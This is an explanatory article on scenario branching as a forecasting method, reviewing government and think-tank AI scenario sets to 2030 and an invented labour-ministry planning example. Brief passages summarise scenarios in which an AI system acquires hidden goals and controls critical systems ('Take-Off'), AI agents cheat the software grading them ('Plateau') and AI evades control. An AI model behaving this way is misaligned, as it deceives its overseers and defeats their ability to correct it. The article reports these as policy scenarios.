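# Scenario branching as a forecasting method

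## What scenario branching is and when to use it

Scenario branching is a forecasting method in which analysts describe a few courses that a domain could take, usually three to five, and name in advance the events that would show which course it is on. The domain may be an oil market, a country's climate policy or the development of artificial intelligence. Each description, called a scenario, covers one possible future and how the present could lead to it. Analysts expect people to read the scenarios together, as a scenario set. Some analysts also rank the scenarios by plausibility, the judgement that a future could happen given what people know now.

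Most of the method comes from scenario planning, a practice that began in the 1950s and is also called scenario analysis or scenario thinking. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) found that definitions of a scenario agree fairly well, although practitioners have complained for decades that nobody agrees on one. Spaniol and Rowland searched a library of texts going back to 1967 for phrases such as "a scenario is", found 405 passages and kept the 77 that were real definitions. In these definitions, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future. It deals with outside forces that its users mostly do not control, and it comes in a set with others that differ from it. The library leaned heavily towards one school of practitioners, which probably increased the agreement. The 26 most common terms in the definitions include no word for a trigger, a rank or a probability.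 Triggers and labels for rank or probability are optional, and many scenario sets lack them.

### The parts of a scenario set

In an invented example, a café owner must decide whether to rent the empty shop next door for ten years. The city may build a tram line down her street or drop the plan. The insurance company across the street, whose staff buy most of her lunches, may stay or move away. The tram line and the insurance company's location are both drivers, factors whose course shapes the future of the domain. They are also critical uncertainties, because they matter a great deal to her and their outcomes are very uncertain. The price of coffee is a driver too, but it does not help her decide because she can pass it on to her customers. A state is one of the outcomes a driver may have at the end of the period, such as "the city builds the line" for the tram line.

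Two drivers with two states each give four combinations. A combination is one state for each driver, with no story written about it yet. The owner rules out the combination in which the tram runs and the insurance company leaves. It is internally inconsistent because the company has told its landlord that it will stay if the tram comes. She turns the other three into scenarios. In "Busy Street", the tram runs and the company stays. In "As Now", the city drops the tram and the company stays anyway. In "Quiet Street", the city drops the tram and the company leaves.

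The council votes on the tram budget in June. That vote is a branching point, an event or decision after which scenarios diverge. Busy Street requires a yes, and the other two scenarios require a no. To tell As Now from Quiet Street, she watches an indicator, the number of floors the company offers to sublet, and sets a trigger in advance. If the company offers more than two floors before the end of the year, she will stop planning for As Now. She may also give each scenario an ordinal label, with Busy Street "most plausible", As Now "less plausible" and Quiet Street "least plausible". These labels rank the scenarios but don't show how much more plausible one is than another. She then looks for a lease that would be acceptable in all three, perhaps three years with an option to extend.

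### How it differs from a forecast, a distribution and a tree

A single forecast of the same future would be one number, such as takings of 400,000 euros for the café in 2030. That is easy to check, but it doesn't show how wrong the forecast may be. A probability distribution shows the uncertainty. The owner might put the median at 400,000 and give an 80% chance to the range from 300,000 to 520,000. But the distribution doesn't show the causes of that uncertainty. Takings of 300,000 could follow from an empty office block or from long tram works outside the door, and a sensible tenant would want a different lease in each case. A scenario set describes these causes separately but leaves out the numbers.

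Probability trees are more similar to scenario branching, and people confuse the two because both have branches. In a probability tree, the branches that leave any one point must be exclusive (no two can happen together) and exhaustive (one of them must happen), so their probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before. In the invented café example, the owner might give the tram a probability of 0.6, and the company a probability of staying of 0.9 if the tram comes and 0.7 if it does not.

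| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tram, company stays (Busy Street) | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Tram, company leaves | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| No tram, company stays (As Now) | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| No tram, company leaves (Quiet Street) | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |

The probabilities of the four paths sum to one. The scenario set had only three members because the owner dropped the scenario with a tram and no company. A tree has to cover every possible future, so she has to keep that path at 0.06 or claim that its probability is zero. She also needs a branch for anything else that might happen, such as a bus lane in place of the tram. A scenario set doesn't have to cover every future, so giving three finished scenarios percentages that sum to 100 doesn't make them a tree. The forecaster would first have to broaden them into classes of outcome with clear boundaries.

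Detail makes the mismatch worse. If the owner adds a rival café opening across the road to Busy Street and gives it a probability of 0.5, the probability of the story falls from 0.54 to 0.27. Adding detail can never raise the probability. A scenario with names, dates and a plot is therefore nearly always improbable as written, even if its outline is sound.

Readers also confuse scenarios with sensitivity analysis and value at risk, two financial techniques that don't describe how events lead to an outcome. *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), a guide from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures for companies that report on climate risk, distinguishes them from scenarios in a footnote. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst recalculates a result under different assumptions to find the effect of a particular variable.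 Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio might suffer within a given time at a given probability.

### Five criteria for a good set

The same guide lists five criteria, which it credits to a 2001 World Bank paper by J. N. Maack. Versions of the list appear throughout the field.

- Plausible: the events are possible, and a reader can believe the account of what happened, why and how.
- Consistent: the story has a strong internal logic, in which actions meet with reactions and nobody overturns present trends without an explanation.
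- Relevant: each scenario, and the set as a whole, adds something that bears on the user's decisions.
- Challenging: the scenarios depart from conventional wisdom and from business as usual.
- Differentiated (the guide has "distinctive"): each scenario rests on a different combination of the key factors, so that the set is more than variations on one theme.

*Entity Scenario Development* (2023), from New Zealand's accounting standards board, the XRB, lists nearly the same criteria on its title page: scenarios should be useful, plausible, consistent and challenging. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025), written for crisis managers, adds creativity.

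It is hard to make scenarios both plausible and challenging, because what a board of directors finds believable is often what it already believes. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, describe plausibility as a shared sense of what is broadly reasonable, which a group negotiates. The group may settle on dull scenarios or on ones that are too challenging. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, always wanted one "surprise-free" scenario in the set. Wack (1985) explained in *Scenarios* that such a future rarely comes to pass, but managers who cannot find their own outlook anywhere in a set will probably feel threatened and reject all of it.

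Relevance is the easiest of the five to miss. Wack's team built an early set of four scenarios that covered a wide span of futures and were each internally consistent, but Shell's top management could not use them. The scenarios put numbers on the obvious uncertainties but gave managers no basis for a judgement. Wack's later sets began with a search for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days, so planners don't need a scenario without one. Removing the futures that could not happen left managers with fewer uncertainties to consider, all of them worth their time.

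None of the five criteria concerns accuracy. A set can meet all of them and miss what happens.

### From RAND to Shell, and the three schools

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, began writing stories about possible nuclear wars in the 1950s. The word "scenario" came from the film business, which had dropped it in favour of "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word and Kahn liked it because it emphasized inventing a story more than forecasting. In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to society and public policy. In France, during the same period, the philosopher Gaston Berger was developing a method he named *la prospective*, in which planners describe a desirable future and use it to guide public policy.

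Shell turned to scenarios because its planning system assumed that the future would bring more of the same. The system, set up worldwide in 1965, looked six years ahead, but Shell's own studies of the year 2000 then indicated that expansion could not continue. Wack, who was at Shell's French company at the time, knew of Kahn's work. He and his colleagues crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and French oil regulation (liberalised or unchanged), to get four scenarios. They soon found that describing each one as fully as a normal plan would almost quadruple the work. Wack then moved to the central planning staff, where he and Edward Newland built up the practice. Shell tried it as an experiment in 1971 and adopted it throughout the group in 1973, dropping the old system. One early scenario had anticipated that year's oil price rise, as Schoemaker and Phadnis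 (2026) recall in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, and the method has been famous since.

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the many techniques that followed into three schools. The schools differ most in how they treat probability.

Intuitive logics is the school of Wack and Shell. A group of managers, often with a few outsiders to challenge their thinking, works through causes and effects and writes several scenarios that explore the limits of what could happen. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The most popular version crosses two critical uncertainties in a two-by-two matrix, much as the French team had done, and the consultancy Global Business Network spread it worldwide. In *The Current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) considered it an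 excellent technique but regretted its dominance, because most practitioners did not know it was one of more than two dozen.

The French prospective school kept Berger's interest in a preferred future and added mathematical methods. Its analysts ask experts for judgements, process them with formal tools and look for the most probable scenarios as well as the desirable one. These two aims are why Spaniol and Rowland classify the school under preferred futures while Wright and colleagues stress its use of probability.

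The third school, probabilistic modified trends, most resembles ordinary forecasting. Analysts extend a trend from past data, list events that could change it, estimate the probability and impact of each, and adjust the trend accordingly. They too look for the most probable scenarios, and like the French school, they depend on specialists who know the models.

### Are scenarios forecasts?

Most practitioners say that scenarios are not forecasts. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures calls them "hypothetical constructs" and rejects the words "forecast" and "prediction". *Scenario Thinking Usage Among Development Actors* quotes the business scholar Michael Porter's 1985 definition of a scenario as "not a forecast, but one possible future outcome". A 2013 Harvard Business Review article on Shell says the company's style of scenario planning was never really about predicting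 the future.

One good reason for the denial is that Wack came to see changing what managers believed about their business as the product of his work, and the document as only a means to it. If that is the aim, a scenario that never happens may still have succeeded, so whether it "came true" is the wrong test. A less flattering reason is that people who offer only a set of stories claim just that certain things could happen, and hardly any event can prove them wrong.

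Wack's own team claimed much more than that. In 1972 it gave Shell's management six scenarios in two families. Wack describes the family in which the oil supply was disrupted as the most likely outcome. The planners built the other family partly to show how much would have to go right to avoid a disruption. One of its scenarios needed three separate "miracles", among them a Saudi output of 24 million barrels a day. By 1973 they had dropped this second family. They held that only two developments could delay the disruption: an oil discovery on the scale of the Middle East's in a country able to spend the revenue, or the consuming countries seizing the producers. By ruling out both, they made a claim that events could have refuted.

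Triggers and plausibility labels make such claims explicit. When the café owner writes that she will stop planning for As Now if more than two floors are sublet, she is claiming that subletting is a sign of departure. If the company sublets four floors and stays for the full ten years, she will be able to see that she was wrong. An ordinal label is harder to test, because less plausible futures sometimes happen and a single surprise doesn't refute the ranking. Over many sets of scenarios, though, the futures an analyst ranks higher should happen more often than those ranked lower. Many followers of intuitive logics prefer not to use the labels, and not only because they fear being wrong. But an analyst who publishes triggers and ranks is forecasting, and readers can check the work against events despite the disclaimer on the cover.

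### When the method suits, and when a number is better

Wack conceded that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, but argued that they fail when people need them most. He cited a study of leading American economic forecasters by Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The forecasters had done well for more than half of the period since 1970 but had missed badly on four occasions. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. The economy shrank by 1.8% that year. This is fair evidence that forecasts break down at turning points, but the study included no scenarios, so it doesn't show that they do better there. Wack was also defending his own department's method.

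The kind of uncertainty is the better guide to whether to use scenarios or a numerical forecast. Wack noticed that the managers who were helpless when faced with his first scenarios regularly put $5 million or $50 million into an oil well without knowing what the drill would find. They could do this because they had geological theory, measurements and similar structures to compare. Wright and colleagues make much the same distinction. They argue that probabilities can be based on reasoning from first principles or on how often something happened in similar cases, and that a unique or unprecedented event offers neither basis. A numerical forecast therefore works better when the question concerns one quantity or event, comparable cases exist, and the answer arrives soon enough for the forecaster to learn from it. It suits a car insurer estimating next year's claims, as well as any decision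 that depends on whether one figure passes a known threshold.

Scenario branching is worth the effort when several uncertain drivers affect one another, so that forecasting each separately would miss their combined effect, and when someone must commit before the outcome is known. The decision-maker then wants a plan that does tolerably well in every scenario, and can use exit clauses and spare capacity to achieve this. Environmental policymakers often face such decisions, and *Looking back on looking forward*, by Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues, reports that a growing number of them use the method. Someone must also be able to change course later, because a trigger is useless without a second option.

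One limit comes from the method's business origins. In the basic form of intuitive logics, the scenarios leave out the organisation that commissions them and describe only outside events, to which the company must respond. That is reasonable for a café on a street that the city controls, but it is a poor fit for the city, or for any government that can change which scenario comes about by passing a law. Such a user has to include its own decisions in the branches.

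A forecaster can usually use both scenarios and probabilities, for different questions. The café owner has no useful statistics on how a tram would affect a street like hers, so scenarios are a good way for her to think about the next ten years. She should ask for a probability for the council's vote in June, because it is a single event with a date, the parties have stated their positions, and the same council has voted on transport budgets before.

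## How governments and researchers use scenarios for AI

Governments that plan for AI must commit money before they know how several uncertain drivers will turn out. In 2025 and 2026, public bodies and research groups published several sets of AI scenarios, most of which end in 2030. Nearly all the makers say they are not predicting the future. Most want officials or managers to stress test an existing plan, which means imagining it in each scenario to find out where it fails.

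### Capability alone, or six drivers

The simplest set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary a single driver, the capability of the most advanced AI systems. They give it four states in 2030:

- Progress Stalls: capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025. AI systems quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they make errors and need detailed prompts and review.
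- Progress Slows: AI systems are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that would take people hours or days. People still check the important decisions.
- Progress Continues: AI systems complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. People set the direction and the limits.
- Progress Accelerates: AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own plans when circumstances change. Robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

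Hobbs and colleagues rate AI capability on nine scales, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Because a system can be strong on one scale and weak on another, each scenario has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The variants of the Progress Accelerates scenario are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

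The evidence behind the four scenarios runs to October 2025 and is mixed on many questions. For a decade, companies had improved their models mainly by training them with more data and computing power. Estimates suggested this could continue until 2030, when a training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 did, but nobody could be sure the gains would continue. AI might also speed up its own development by writing code. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence ruled out none of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted agreed.

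Given that conclusion, a ministry should not plan for only one of the four scenarios. But they range from no progress to machines that surpass people, which excludes very little, so they don't help the ministry decide where to spend first. The lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, is also out of date. It assumes that gains stop after 2025, but models kept improving in 2026, so a halt now would leave AI more capable than the paper describes.

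In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), even the slowest path leads to AI systems in 2030 that are substantially more capable than those of June 2026, when the office published the set. The office, which advises British ministers, developed the scenarios with the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems, and the government's technology department. The set replaces the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which was built in 2023.

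The new set varies six drivers, and the office scores every scenario on each of them from 1 to 5. Capability is one. The others are:

- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries lead, and who can use their models
- security: whether AI systems stay under control, and how far malicious people exploit them
- adoption: how widely people and firms use AI, and how much they let it do alone
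- labour displacement: whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them
- global cooperation: how far countries agree on rules for AI or fight over it.

In the British scenarios, AI capability follows one of three paths. On the slow path, AI systems complete tasks in fields such as software that would take an experienced person days, and on the middle path, tasks that would take a month or longer. The three paths closely match the OECD's upper three scenarios, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the two teams did not work independently. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios.

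The other five drivers split the three paths into five futures. The office describes two futures on the slow path. In "Slow Burn", law, safety worries and public opposition limit what organisations let AI do, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In "Open Frontier", progress slows just as much, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with leading companies' closed models. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

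On the middle path, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, people stay in charge of most tasks, American allies agree on safety standards, and British unemployment stays stable while the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies dominate the market and firms replace their office staff. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad.

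The fast path has one future, "Take-Off". From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the United States and China are in an arms race. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training. Its operators dismiss the warnings and have given it control over critical systems.

A labour ministry can learn from this set, but not from the OECD's, that the same level of AI capability can lead to very different employment outcomes. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same level of capability, yet one has stable employment and the other has unemployment as high as in a recession. An official who knew only that progress would continue would not know which to prepare for.

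The extra drivers make it harder to separate the effect of each one. Six drivers with only two states each would already give 64 combinations, and the office had room for five scenarios, so some drivers always vary together. Very fast progress appears only in Take-Off, along with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. The reader therefore can't tell how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from neglected safety, and there is no scenario in which AI progresses very fast and stays under control. AI use is also extensive in every scenario where progress continues or accelerates, which the office lists as a limitation. It accepts that adoption of very capable AI could stay low if legal or cultural barriers held, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

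### A set with dated stories

The OECD and British sets mostly describe the world in 2030, with few dates before then. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead wrote its scenarios as year-by-year stories. *The future of AI* contains five of them for policymakers, each with two endings. CFG groups them by two main variables: whether automated research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose AI or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. Nine yes/no drivers, which CFG selected from a list of 25, underlie these variables. The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and exchanged ideas with other scenario writers, including the makers of AI 2027, a detailed story of rapid progress.

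In the "Plateau" scenario, for example, AI companies run short of high-quality text, their AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company, which CFG calls FrontierAI, bets on a last training run with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model.

In one ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares collapse, but cheap AI tools spread and most people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival company releases a comparable open-weight model a few months later. By December 2027, a research collective has removed the model's safeguards. Hackers then use the uncensored versions against retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

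The training run is a branching point, because the two endings share everything before it. A policymaker who reads Plateau learns that slow progress until 2027 doesn't guarantee a calm 2028. But the story gives no advance sign of how the run will turn out, and no figure that should make a government change its plans.

CFG came close to providing such figures elsewhere, when it wrote precise definitions to decide whether each of the nine drivers is a yes or a no. Automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Powerful open-weight models count as existing once anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train. A government could adopt these thresholds as triggers, but CFG wrote them to sort its scenarios and attached no action to them.

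CFG also selected scenarios based on what it thought policymakers needed to read. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it did so because misuse matters more to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because it considered such futures unlikely. The number of scenarios in which open models lead to disaster is therefore not evidence of how likely that outcome is.

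### Scenarios for daily life and for work

*Foresight on AI*, by the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, draws together 20 insights from the office's earlier work on AI and presents four scenarios. In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and AI systems are in nearly every public and private space. In "Wired for connection", people trust AI companions to manage their friendships and love lives. In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions have rushed to use unreliable AI, and people harmed by its mistakes can't find anyone to hold responsible. The fourth scenario is "Automation's ripples and riptides".

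Much of the report consists of comics, invented documents and very short stories. In one, a mother reads on a school's web page that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates. In another, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats and is instantly rejected, apparently because her landlord's software has recorded her brother, who babysits at night, as a frequent visitor. A sign in a forest warns hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear. Officials can recognise a privacy or tenancy law problem in these scenes much faster than in a problem-solving score.

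But the four scenarios are closer to themes than to branches. Canada could have the school sensors, the AI companions and the landlord's software all in the same year, so no event could show that it was heading for one scenario and away from the others. Policy Horizons Canada gives no policy advice and asks readers to use the scenarios to question their assumptions, which does not require the scenarios to be mutually exclusive.

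Two sets of scenarios for business leaders use more familiar designs. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a two-by-two matrix to cross the speed of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. According to the Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, fast progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers have the right skills and to "The Age of Displacement" if they don't. Slow progress leads to a "Co-Pilot Economy" or to "Stalled Progress".

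The last name is easy to confuse with the OECD's Progress Stalls, but in the Forum's version AI still advances gradually, and too few workers have the skills to use it. The Forum recommends "no-regret" strategies that should help a company in all four futures, such as starting with small projects and planning technology and staffing together. Employers also have some influence over which of the four futures they get, because they can train their staff.

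In *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, an opinion article from the Wharton business school, Snyder (2026) also offers business leaders four scenarios to plan for. Snyder starts from recent events that point in different directions, including AI agents breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An article by one person can respond to such news much sooner than a set of government scenarios can. The British office, for example, built its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025.

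### Likelihood, triggers and government action

| Set | Drivers varied | Futures | Horizon | Likelihood stated? | Triggers given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 6 | 5 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | No | No; users decide what to monitor |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | 1, on nine scales | 4, with eight variants | 2030 | No | No |
| CFG | 2 main ones, from a list of 9 | 5, with two endings each | 2029 in Plateau | No | No, but the stories have branching points |
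| Policy Horizons Canada | No list of drivers | 4 | No single date; some scenes are set in 2035 | No | No |
| World Economic Forum | 2 | 4 | 2030 | No | None in its summary |

None of these groups gives probabilities for its scenarios or ranks them by likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI's course is too uncertain for probabilities, and the Government Office for Science says that likelihood is outside the scope of its work. Yet some of the office's "key findings" are forecasts. For example, it expects a few large companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. This suggests that the office considers Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced AI, less likely than a future with a few dominant companies. CFG similarly tells readers that scenarios without disruption are unlikely.

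Triggers are missing too. The British office comes closest to providing them when it tells policy teams to ask how they would know they were moving towards one of the futures, and what they would have to measure. These are the right questions, but each department has to answer them alone. Two departments using the same scenarios could watch different indicators and disagree about which future had begun.

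Scenario makers treat government action in very different ways. The British office deliberately assumes that the UK government does nothing new in response to AI, so that later ministers can use the scenarios to test what they should do. Teams then consider policy in exercises that the office recommends. One is stress testing. Another, backcasting, starts from the future that a team wants in 2030 and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a third, the team adds an unexpected shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on, and asks which future it would make more likely.

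The office could not keep British policy out entirely. In Augmented Growth, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which include the UK, agree on safety standards, and AI transforms public services. It is hard to see how either could happen without the British government. The assumption also affects how to read the darker scenarios. The unemployment in Transformation Economy is what the office thinks could happen if the government did not respond for about four years, so it would be too gloomy as a forecast unless ministers really did nothing.

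CFG's scenarios include governments as actors. One of the nine drivers is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. In the violent ending of Plateau, governments ban the open publication of large models after the damage has begun, which lets policymakers see what a late response might look like. Including government policies also makes the scenarios less suitable for testing a new policy, because a team would first have to remove the ones CFG wrote in.

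### RAND's case for using forecasts to build scenarios

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise against planning around a predicted arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a government might do instead of using scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields. Several kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues take that shift seriously, but they put much less trust in the dates themselves.

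One reason is that the dates depend heavily on the question. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that the report uses, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. One year earlier, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. Rewording a question without changing the definition can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Another reason is that forecasters have no record of past AGI forecasts that came true or failed, so nobody can check whose method works.

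Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI to military contingency planning. Military planners may disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one without waiting to agree. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way, to help build a range of scenarios. They also point out that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether their own decisions would change it. Forecasters should therefore estimate how the outlook would differ under different policies.

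Sarma and colleagues argue against forecasting a single date, but they believe that trends in computing power and investment contain information about the near future. They also propose triggers, which the published scenario sets lack. They say governments should revise plans that assume a distant AGI if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The software trigger would fit the OECD set well, because it falls between the tasks of hours or days in Progress Slows and the tasks of a month in Progress Continues. The research trigger is harder to use because AI companies are in the best position to measure how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that competition may make these companies reluctant to share the figure.

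The comparison with military planning doesn't remove the need to judge how likely each scenario is. A finance ministry with money for one large programme may have to choose between retraining workers for the Transformation Economy scenario and securing critical systems against the Take-Off scenario. If it considered only the consequences, it would prepare for the worst scenario every time. Sarma and colleagues argue that preparation for hard scenarios often helps in easier ones too, but they appeal to experience and offer no test. They endorse no particular forecast or scenario. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text, and that researchers directed, checked and revised it. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that if those forecasters are right, much of the preparation may come too late.

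### Whether the sets have changed any decisions

The scenarios' makers report that people use them, but none names a decision that the scenarios changed. The British government's chief scientific adviser writes in the foreword to the 2026 set that officials across government have used the earlier set to stress-test policies. She doesn't say which policies they tested or what they changed.

The OECD states on its page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by experts from many countries. In the paper, Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of that report's writing team for discussions and input, so agreement between the two documents does not independently confirm the paper's four scenarios. The report informs governments, so this use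 of the scenarios is one step removed from any decision.

In the most concrete example, the British health department adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its plans for health and social care. It assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also reinterpreted the drivers for its own field, so that global cooperation, for instance, partly meant whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

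The Government Office for Science tells departments to test a policy against all five futures. The health department dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so it lost the chance to find out which of its plans would fail if progress slowed. Two of the department's officials supplied the case study, which describes in detail how the team adapted the scenarios but mentions no plan that the department changed, delayed or abandoned because of them.

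## Setting the question and choosing the drivers

A scenario set should start from a decision that someone has to make, because the decision determines which drivers matter. The practical steps from here on use an invented example with illustrative numbers. A labour ministry in a small European country wants to retrain office workers whose jobs AI may change. In spring 2027 it can either sign a contract for twenty training centres or build ten and decide in January 2031 whether to build the other ten. It wants to know what AI could be like at the end of 2030 and whether the country would then need the second ten.

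### The question, the date and the scope

"Will we need the other ten centres?" is a better question for the ministry than "What is the future of AI?" because officials can say which facts would change the answer. Almost any fact about AI would help to answer the broader question.

They also need to know what kind of answer they want. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older distinction between scenarios about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a particular target. The ministry is asking what can happen.

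The ministry chose the end of 2030 because its second decision falls a few weeks later. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German guide for European decision-makers, looks only 36 months ahead. It argues that beyond that point, capability, investment and institutional responses affect one another in ways too hard to disentangle for planning.

The date also affects which drivers could still turn out differently. The appliedAI Institute doesn't count the construction of data centres as a driver, because a data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation. Past decisions have therefore largely fixed what will be running within three years. The ministry keeps investment on its list because its date is further away, and companies still have time to build or cancel data centres before then.

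The ministry bases its scope on a choice made by Britain's Government Office for Science, which considers only the most capable general-purpose systems when it scores capability but includes cheaper and narrower ones when it scores adoption. An insurer may need fewer clerks even if it uses a model well behind the best one. The ministry therefore includes AI systems of every kind and from any country, but considers only their effects on office work in its own country.

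### Sorting the candidates

The next step is a long list of candidate drivers. Each official gives every candidate two scores from 1 to 5, before the group discusses them. Importance is how much the decision would change if the driver went the other way. Uncertainty is how far apart the outcomes are that could still happen by the end of 2030. After the discussion, part of the ministry's list looks like this:

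| Candidate | Importance | Uncertainty | What the ministry does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI capability | 5 | 5 | Driver A |
| Investment in computing | 4 | 4 | Driver B |
| Government limits on frontier training (training the most advanced models) | 4 | 4 | Driver C |
| Workplace adoption | 5 | 4 | Driver D |
| Number of people of working age | 4 | 1 | Puts the same figure in every scenario |
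| Availability of the open-weight models of 2026 | 4 | 1 | Assumes it in every scenario |
| Progress in robotics | 2 | 4 | Drops it |
| War over Taiwan | 4 | 4 | Treats it as a possible cause of changes in A and B |
| Unemployment among office staff | 5 | 5 | Works it out for each scenario |

Candidate drivers that score high on both importance and uncertainty are the critical uncertainties. Important candidates with low uncertainty are nearly settled, much like Wack's predetermined elements, and belong in every scenario. For example, nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2030 has already been born, and no company can withdraw the open-weight models of 2026 because people have already downloaded them.

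A candidate driver can become settled while the work is going on. CFG's candidates included the result of the American presidential election of November 2024, which was known long before the scenarios were finished. The opposite mistake is to treat an open driver as settled, as the British health department did when it assumed that AI would be highly capable.

The importance score depends on who is asking. The appliedAI Institute includes robotics among its four drivers because it wants to know how fast AI will advance in general. The ministry drops robotics because the centres train office workers. The institute also requires that people can track a driver through observable signals, which is a sensible extra test. It leaves out regulation because it argues that rules affect how people use AI rather than how capable it becomes. That is true of most rules, but a law against very large training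 runs would limit capability directly, so the ministry keeps driver C.

### Causes, consequences and the user's own actions

Unemployment among office staff has the highest possible scores in the table, but the ministry doesn't use it as a driver because it is a consequence of the other factors and is what the ministry hopes to learn about from the scenarios.

CFG used similar reasoning to cut its 25 candidates to nine. It kept those most independent of one another and called the rest "upstream" or "downstream". A conflict over Taiwan is upstream, because it would affect AI through the supply of chips and the rivalry between the United States and China. Job loss is downstream, because CFG thinks it depends largely on how much AI systems can do on their own.

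The Government Office for Science made the opposite choice and used labour displacement as a driver. This let it describe a future in which nearly every firm uses AI and few people lose their jobs, without deriving the job losses from the other drivers. But the choice doesn't suit the ministry, which wants to know whether broad adoption would put clerks out of work. It can't learn that from scenarios that assume the level of job losses from the start.

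The user also has to decide whether to include its own actions as drivers. The British office left new British policy out of both its sets, although it conceded in the 2023 set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. The labour ministry also leaves out its training centres, because they are the plan it wants to test. It keeps workplace adoption, which it can encourage with grants but can't control. If the user were the United States Congress, driver C would have to come off the list because it would be one of Congress's own options.

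### How many drivers: the British example

The British office defines each of its six drivers by describing the two ends of a scale from 1 to 5. In short, they are:

| Driver | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems, and access is expensive | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
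| Security | AI often evades control, and harm is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and harm is rarer and milder |
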